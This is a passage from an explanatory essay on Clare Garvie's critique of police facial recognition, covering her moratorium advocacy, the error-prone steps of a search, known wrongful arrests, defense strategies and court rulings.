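The due process argument was the most practical of the four. Garvie said that defendants often never learned that police had used facial recognition, although a search can produce Brady material, evidence favorable to the defense that prosecutors must disclose. She gave Massie an example from Washington County, Oregon, where the sheriff's office had charged a man whom the software rated a 70% match even though it rated someone else at 90%. She said the algorithm was in effect a witness pointing to a different suspect. Courts had not readily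 accepted this kind of argument. Willie Lynch had sought the other photos from the search that identified him, but a Florida appeals court ruled against him in 2018 because he had not shown that they would probably have changed the result of his trial.

Garvie also said that the vast majority of the nearly 3,000 people arrested in New York after facial recognition searches had not been told about the searches. She based this on conversations with public defenders rather than a review of the case files, so it is better read as an informed estimate.

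Few of these questions had reached the higher courts. Neema Singh Guliani of the ACLU testified that no federal appeals court had directly ruled on real-time scanning or on searches of license photos, largely because defendants can't challenge a search they don't know about. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who spoke just before Garvie, said that "the Fourth Amendment will not save us" and concluded that Congress should act without waiting for judges.

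### From regulation to a moratorium

Garvie announced her change of mind when the 2019 reports came out. "I used to think that we could control face recognition through comprehensive legislation," she said in a statement quoted by Georgetown Law. She added that this might still be possible one day, but that "new information" had persuaded her to support a pause.

*America Under Watch* gave three reasons for the change. Police in Baltimore County had used facial recognition to arrest people at the 2015 protests over the death of Freddie Gray. A Brown University student had been wrongly named as a suspect in the Easter bombings in Sri Lanka. And researchers had confirmed that the technology was still biased by race and gender.

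This evidence was uneven. The Baltimore account came from a case study by Geofeedia, a company that had worked with the police there. The student's case arose from an investigation in Sri Lanka, so it reveals little about American police. Some of the best-known research, by Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, tested software that guesses a person's gender, a different task from identification. The ACLU's test, in which Amazon's software falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mug shots, was closer to police work. But the Center's own records from New York, Detroit and Chicago were probably the best argument for a pause, because they showed American police buying and using these systems with few rules.

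Garvie argued that the moratorium should last "until comprehensive rules are put in place," or, in her New York Times article as quoted by the IAPP, until lawmakers could develop "legal restrictions limiting its use and scope." She set no accuracy target for ending it. When two members of Congress asked about progress in the technology, she replied that better algorithms would not help if police submitted bad photos.

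She also did not say exactly what the rules should contain. Asked about a federal minimum, she suggested prohibiting uses that would violate the Constitution, which leaves most of the difficult questions open. She was more specific with Representative Robin Kelly, saying that some communities might reasonably allow facial recognition to identify a person in custody when police had probable cause and fingerprinting had failed. She said legislatures, not police departments, should make that decision. Garvie did not call for a permanent ban, though she and Moy wrote that places choosing one were "amply justified."

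Other supporters of a pause wanted different conditions. Buolamwini told the committee that the pause should last until scientific evidence showed the technology was mature. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed delaying use until police could demonstrate a 95% confidence threshold across demographic groups. Ferguson wanted to ban scanning without individual suspicion and to require more than probable cause for other searches. He supported a pause only if Congress failed to regulate. An opinion article in The New York Times went further, expressing doubt that anything could ever justify lifting a ban.

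The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, opposed any halt. Its *Statement to the House Committee on Oversight and Reform Regarding Facial Recognition* (2019) conceded that Congress could do more to make government use fair and reliable, but called bans and moratoriums "misguided" because they would undercut efforts to make the police more efficient and effective. ITIF and Garvie agreed that better rules were needed and disagreed about whether police should keep running facial recognition searches in the meantime. A pause could leave some crimes unsolved, but O'Neill's arrest figures do not show how many of those cases detectives could have solved without the technology.

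Cedric Alexander, a 40-year police veteran and former president of the National Organization of Black Law Enforcement Executives, spoke for law enforcement on the panel. He cited the Center's research and agreed that police often used facial recognition without proper training, policies or openness. But he said he cringed at talk of a complete halt, and he called San Francisco's proposed ban an "understandable overreaction." He softened slightly by the end of the hearing, saying that he still preferred to avoid a moratorium but that "some pause" deserved consideration if the harms were as serious as the other witnesses believed.

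### What cities, states and Congress did

On May 14, 2019, two days before Garvie's reports came out, San Francisco's supervisors voted to ban city agencies from using facial recognition. Garvie cited the ban as a sign that local leaders were "waking up to the danger." Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, soon passed their own bans, according to an opinion article reposted by Almendron. Guliani told the committee that 13 localities already required a public process and a vote before police could deploy new surveillance technology.

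Several states later passed laws, and they chose quite different approaches:

- Vermont barred most police use in 2020 until the legislature authorized it, which is close to the moratorium Garvie wanted.
- Massachusetts adopted a court-order requirement for many police searches in 2020.
- Maine prohibited most government use in 2021, with exceptions for serious crimes.
- Virginia required legislative approval for local police systems in 2021, then replaced that rule a year later with a law permitting listed uses and setting an accuracy standard.
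- Maryland restricted searches to listed crimes in 2024 and provided that a match could not be the only basis for probable cause.

Some of these measures resemble proposals in the Center's reports, but many other groups were campaigning for similar rules, so the resemblance alone does not show that Garvie influenced the measures.

The 2019 hearing produced unusual agreement between the parties. Jim Jordan, the committee's senior Republican, said it was "time for a time out," and the Democratic chairman, Elijah Cummings, predicted legislation. Garvie told members they had considerable leverage because federal grants had paid for most state and local systems. The committee held further hearings in June 2019 and January 2020. At the June hearing, Cummings entered into the record a coalition letter calling for a federal moratorium. He died that October. Democrats introduced a moratorium bill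 in June 2020, but it did not pass, and versions introduced in 2021 and 2023 also failed.

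## How reliable is a police search, and how can defense lawyers challenge it?

Garvie had moved to NACDL by the time the Center published her report *A Forensic Without the Science* in December 2022. In it, she concluded that nobody knew how often a police search identifies the right person. NIST had tested algorithms for years, and psychologists had tested how well people match photos of strangers. But Garvie found no study that tested algorithms and human reviewers together as police use them, with the poor pictures and untrained reviewers of ordinary investigations.

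Garvie drew on 20,000 documents from public records requests and on existing research in computer science, forensic science and psychology, according to Security Management's *New Research Identifies Weaknesses in Policies, Procedures for U.S. Law Enforcement*. The report contains no new experiment. Her contribution was to treat facial recognition as a forensic method, like fingerprint comparison, which its users should have to validate before anyone relies on it. She acknowledged in an interview, Grid's *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause?* (2022), that the paper "doesn't definitively answer" how reliable a lead is. The summary on the Center's web page, Georgetown Law's *A Forensic Without the Science*, goes further, calling police facial recognition "likely an unreliable source of identity evidence." That stronger claim depends on what can go wrong during a search, because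 an unknown error rate is not necessarily high.

### Five places for a mistake

Garvie divided a search into five steps in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, a May 2023 article for NACDL's magazine, *The Champion*.

An officer begins by choosing the probe photo, often from many frames of video. Blur, bad light, a hat or a turned head leaves less of the face to measure, and the United States has no general minimum standard for picture quality. In an affidavit for a criminal case in June 2021, Garvie pointed out that if one frame from a video returns the defendant and another returns nobody, the defense has a reason to doubt the match.

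The officer may also choose the database. If it does not include the person police want, every candidate is wrong. A larger database is more likely to include that person, but it also holds more people who look like him. Some police search the database of Clearview AI, a company that had collected more than 30 billion photos from the internet by 2023. An online photo may come from an account with a false name.

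Many systems then let the officer edit the photo. In 2019, Garvie documented officers pasting in another person's features, and in the affidavit she compared this to giving the software a mixed biometric sample. New York's police had stopped using Photoshop for searches by the time of the Grid interview.

Researchers have tested the algorithm's search more thoroughly than the other parts of a police search. NIST has found that accuracy depends heavily on which company made the algorithm, and some algorithms perform worse on women, darker-skinned people, the young and the old. Police do not always have a recent version. Security Management reported that in 2016 the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, was using an algorithm that had not been updated in four years.

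The scores are also easy to misread. A score of 99% means that the software rates two pictures as very similar, not that there is a 99% chance they show the same person. Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, in 2024 after a search returned him as a 93% match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The State Attorney's Office later said there would be no charges.

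Finally, a person reviews the candidates. Garvie reported that people make mistakes in 10% to more than 60% of comparisons of unfamiliar faces, depending on picture quality, pose, age differences and how alike the faces are. In one early study, the error rate reached 30% even with high-quality images. A scientific working group made up mostly of law enforcement representatives recommends at least six months of full-time supervised training for people who review candidates, but the recommendation is voluntary.

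Reviewers may also see each candidate's arrest record, which can tempt them to choose someone whose past fits the crime even when another candidate looks more like the person in the photo. New York police records describe one person whom officers investigated and eventually charged even though the software had ranked 318 others as more similar. This shows how much can depend on the reviewer's judgment, though it does not prove that police charged the wrong person.

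### Why testing the parts is not enough

Testing the software and the people separately doesn't reveal the error rate of a search, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every search returns 50 different people. At most one of them is the suspect, and none is if he isn't in the database. When the suspect is on the list, the reviewer picks him 80% of the time, someone else 10% of the time, and nobody the remaining 10%. When he isn't on the list, the reviewer still picks somebody 30% of the time.

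If the suspect is on the list in 60 out of 100 searches, police get 66 leads, and 18 of them (27%) are wrong. If he is on the list in only 20, they get 42 leads, and 26 of them (62%) are wrong. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, so the error rate is higher in the second only because the suspect is on the list less often. When police run a search, they usually have no way of knowing how often that is.

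Police departments often describe the reviewer as a check on the software. Garvie argued that the check is weak because people and algorithms both tend to confuse two people of the same race, sex and age. Reviewers also know what the software has suggested. Her affidavit cited a 2020 experiment by John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin, which found that people's judgments about faces shifted toward an answer they had been given beforehand, whether it came from a person or a machine.

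A later Federation of American Scientists paper, *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), supports her on this point. It notes that the software is often more accurate than people and that its errors come in hard cases, so reviewers may be unable to correct them.

Face identification researchers told the UK Parliament that pooling the judgments of several people and several algorithms gives the best accuracy. But pooling helps most when the judgments are independent. In a typical police search, one person chooses from a list that the software has already ranked, so the finding supports redesigning the review more than trusting it as it is.

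### How a lead becomes an arrest

Most police agencies respond to these doubts by saying that a match is only an investigative lead. The Michigan State Police print a warning in capital letters at the top of their lead reports, telling officers that a match is not probable cause. Garvie found that few policies, if any, explained how much further evidence officers needed or how independent of the search it had to be. She told Grid she was most surprised to find about half a dozen cases in which the search was the only thing connecting the arrested person to the crime.

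In 2019, for example, police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks after a facial recognition match. The only further step Garvie found was that a detective who had not witnessed the crime compared the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot. Parks considered pleading guilty because he feared a 20-year sentence. The ACLU article *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, 2026) reports that police had not waited for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

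Detroit detectives investigating Robert Williams showed a photo lineup to a woman who had not seen the crime and had only watched the security footage. She picked Williams, and police jailed him for a crime he had not committed.

In both cases the police treated someone's agreement that the man looked like the person in the picture as new evidence. It added very little, because the software had selected him for that resemblance. A lineup can repeat the error even with a real eyewitness, because the software has supplied a lookalike and the people in the other photos may look less like the culprit. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups of this kind. Evidence of where the man was at the time, such as phone or work records, would be a much better test because it does not depend on his face.

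### The number of known cases

Garvie counted at least three wrongful arrests in her 2022 report and five in an article a few months later, all of Black men. The ACLU's count reached 14 in April 2026. Most of those people were Black, but the fourteenth, Kimberlee Williams, is a white grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland when police there obtained warrants for her arrest. A bank investigator had emailed a security camera image to a network of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. She spent six months in jail. In its letter to the police in Montgomery County, one of the three Maryland counties involved, the ACLU (2026) blamed both the incorrect match and inadequate follow-up.

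At least two more cases are not on the ACLU's list, bringing the known total to at least 16. In one, Kentucky police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. In the other, described by Payne (2026) in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Jacksonville sheriff's officers investigated a 38-year-old Florida father called "Nick." The investigation cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter.

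There is no agreed count of wrongful arrests that followed facial recognition searches. The Federation of American Scientists reported at least nine in March 2026, and the ACLU reported 14 a month later. Both figures are minimums, since cases can take years to surface. By the ACLU's dates, seven of the 14 people on its list had already been arrested when Garvie's report came out, but the report named only three. Kimberlee Williams was one of the seven, and her case took almost five years to reach the ACLU's list.

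Garvie has estimated that police had used facial recognition in 100,000 cases or more by 2022. Dividing the 16 known mistakes by that figure would not give an error rate, because her estimate is rough and the 16 are only the people who managed to show that police had the wrong person and whose cases became public.

### Advice for the defense

Garvie wrote the 2022 report partly because defense lawyers kept asking her how to tell whether police had used facial recognition in a case and what they could do about it. She trained defense lawyers at NACDL, and North Carolina's public defense office told lawyers on its Forensic Resources website that she was available to consult. She was already giving expert evidence before she joined NACDL, including in a July 2019 affidavit that NACDL hosts.

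In her 2021 affidavit, Garvie applied the research to a single case. A lieutenant had run the search, and a detective who knew that the software had suggested the defendant had compared the two photos. The criminal complaint mentioned a similar baseball cap in a backpack but little other independent evidence. It did not mention a photo lineup, although there had been eyewitnesses. It also left out the quality of the probe photo, any edits to it, the candidate list and the two officers' training. Garvie concluded that the defense needed all of this information to judge how reliable the identification was.

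In her 2023 NACDL article, Garvie turned that reasoning into a legal strategy. The first obstacle is that police reports often omit the search or identify it only by a company's name. She suggested that lawyers could request facial recognition records in every case where identity is disputed and police have a picture of the suspect. Prosecutors would then have to hand over the records or deny that police had used the technology. If police have not kept the records, that may help the defense get the case dropped or negotiate a better plea.

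She said the records count as Brady material because they may point to someone else, as she had already told Congress, and because they may help the defense challenge the identification as it would an eyewitness's. The defense could ask how good a view the software and the officer had and how confident they were.

Garvie described the failure to disclose searches as 21 years of due process violations in many places, and as a "constitutional crisis." That is too sweeping, because prosecutors violate the *Brady* rule only when the favorable evidence they withhold is important enough that it might have changed the outcome. A blurry probe photo would matter a great deal in a theft case with no other evidence, but much less if police caught the defendant with the stolen goods.

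The article also recommended requesting a hearing on the reliability of the identification and moving to suppress it, which means asking the judge to exclude it. If prosecutors offer the match itself as evidence at trial, it has to pass one of two tests, depending on the state. Under the *Frye* test, the judge considers whether experts in the field generally accept the method. Under the *Daubert* test, the judge considers whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use and whether scientists widely accept it. Garvie argued that facial recognition as police use it would have difficulty meeting any of these requirements.

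### How courts have responded

Judges have largely agreed with Garvie about trial evidence. In *People v. Reyes* (2020), a New York court said that experts did not agree that matches were reliable enough to identify someone in court. But prosecutors rarely need to introduce the match, because they can present the witness or officer who later identified the defendant. The court then never considers the search that led police to him.

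In *People v. Gomez* (2022), another New York court considered that later step. Police said the search had produced only a lead. They had then sent the video of the crime to an officer who had previously arrested the man the search suggested. The judge granted a hearing on whether this procedure was unduly suggestive. In *United States v. Turner*, a federal court in New Jersey granted a broader hearing that year, after the defense argued that photo editing, bias and human error could affect the whole identification. Both courts gave defendants a chance to make Garvie's argument but did not decide whether it was right.

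Other courts have been less receptive. Garvie criticized the logic of the Florida ruling that required Willie Lynch to show that the other photos from his search resembled him before he could see them.

More recent disputes concern what police tell the judge who signs a warrant. Cleveland police investigating a murder got a warrant to search Qeyeon Tolbert's home without disclosing that they had relied on facial recognition. They found a gun they said was the murder weapon, but the trial judge excluded the evidence and prosecutors appealed, according to ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns*. NACDL joined the ACLU in a brief defending the judge's decision, which Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* described as a challenge to using the technology to establish probable cause.

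The clearest ruling came in November 2026 in *Osorio v. Kilmer*. A detective in Florence, Kentucky, had allegedly relied on facial recognition alone to identify Osorio as a check fraud suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed he had not been at the bank. Judge S. Chad Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also denied the detective immunity at that stage.

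The decision supports Garvie's view that a lead needs independent evidence, but it only allows the lawsuit to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing. It also does not specify how much corroboration is enough. Detroit partly addressed this in its settlement with Robert Williams, which bars officers from seeking an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo lineup. Indiana has passed a similar law.

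### Replies from her critics

Facial recognition algorithms have improved in NIST's tests, which supporters can cite in the technology's favor. Garvie agrees that algorithms have become dramatically better, and a better algorithm should produce fewer wrong candidates from the same photo. However, this improvement addresses her concern about only one of the five steps. NIST's figures do not measure how often an officer chooses the wrong person from a list, or how the software handles every kind of edited or low-quality picture that police submit.

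Police also reply that searches produce useful leads, as New York's commissioner did in 2019. A method can be useful even if it is often wrong, provided that officers check each lead properly. This reply works well against criticism of the search alone, but less well against Garvie, whose examples concern how officers check leads. In Dillon's case, police said that two witnesses had also picked him. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf, alleges that the warrant application did not mention that the probe photo was of poor quality or that license plate records indicated his vehicles had not been in the county.

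The legal scholar Henry Perritt considers facial recognition a useful tool that existing criminal procedure can handle. He opposes broad restrictions and argues that trials should not become general debates about the technology. To illustrate the need for it, he invents a murder in a store with no witnesses, where a camera has recorded the killer's full face. The example is persuasive because the picture is so clear, but Garvie's doubts are greatest about searches that use poor pictures.

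Perritt and Garvie agree on more than this suggests. Perritt also wants defendants to be told how reliable a match is, and most of Garvie's advice is about the details of a particular search. His argument is a reply to lawyers who want to challenge facial recognition as a whole, but it does not supply the missing error rate. Without one, a jury would find it hard to decide how much weight a match deserves.

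In the 2022 report, Garvie asked for research into whether police searches were reliable, rather than an immediate end to them. She wrote that if safeguards against error and bias proved impossible, the right response might be to "eliminate the use of face recognition in criminal investigations entirely." She most feared that a court would accept a match as proof of identity before that research existed, and that other courts would follow the precedent whatever scientists later found.

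### From police searches to counterterrorism

In July 2024, Garvie applied the same reasoning to AI in counterterrorism in a statement to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. One of her examples was Faception, an Israeli company that claimed its software could tell from people's faces whether they were likely to be terrorists. She warned the board about "junk science" and asked whether an agency needed AI at all for a given task.

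Faception's claim is much harder to defend than a facial recognition match. Investigators can check a match against records of a person's identity and whereabouts, but no sound evidence shows that a face reveals an intention to commit terrorism. Terrorists are also so rare that even a fairly accurate test would mostly flag innocent people. Agencies should ask Garvie's question, whether a tool needs AI, before they ask about its error rate, because an agency that can do the job with a simpler method has no reason to take on the risk.
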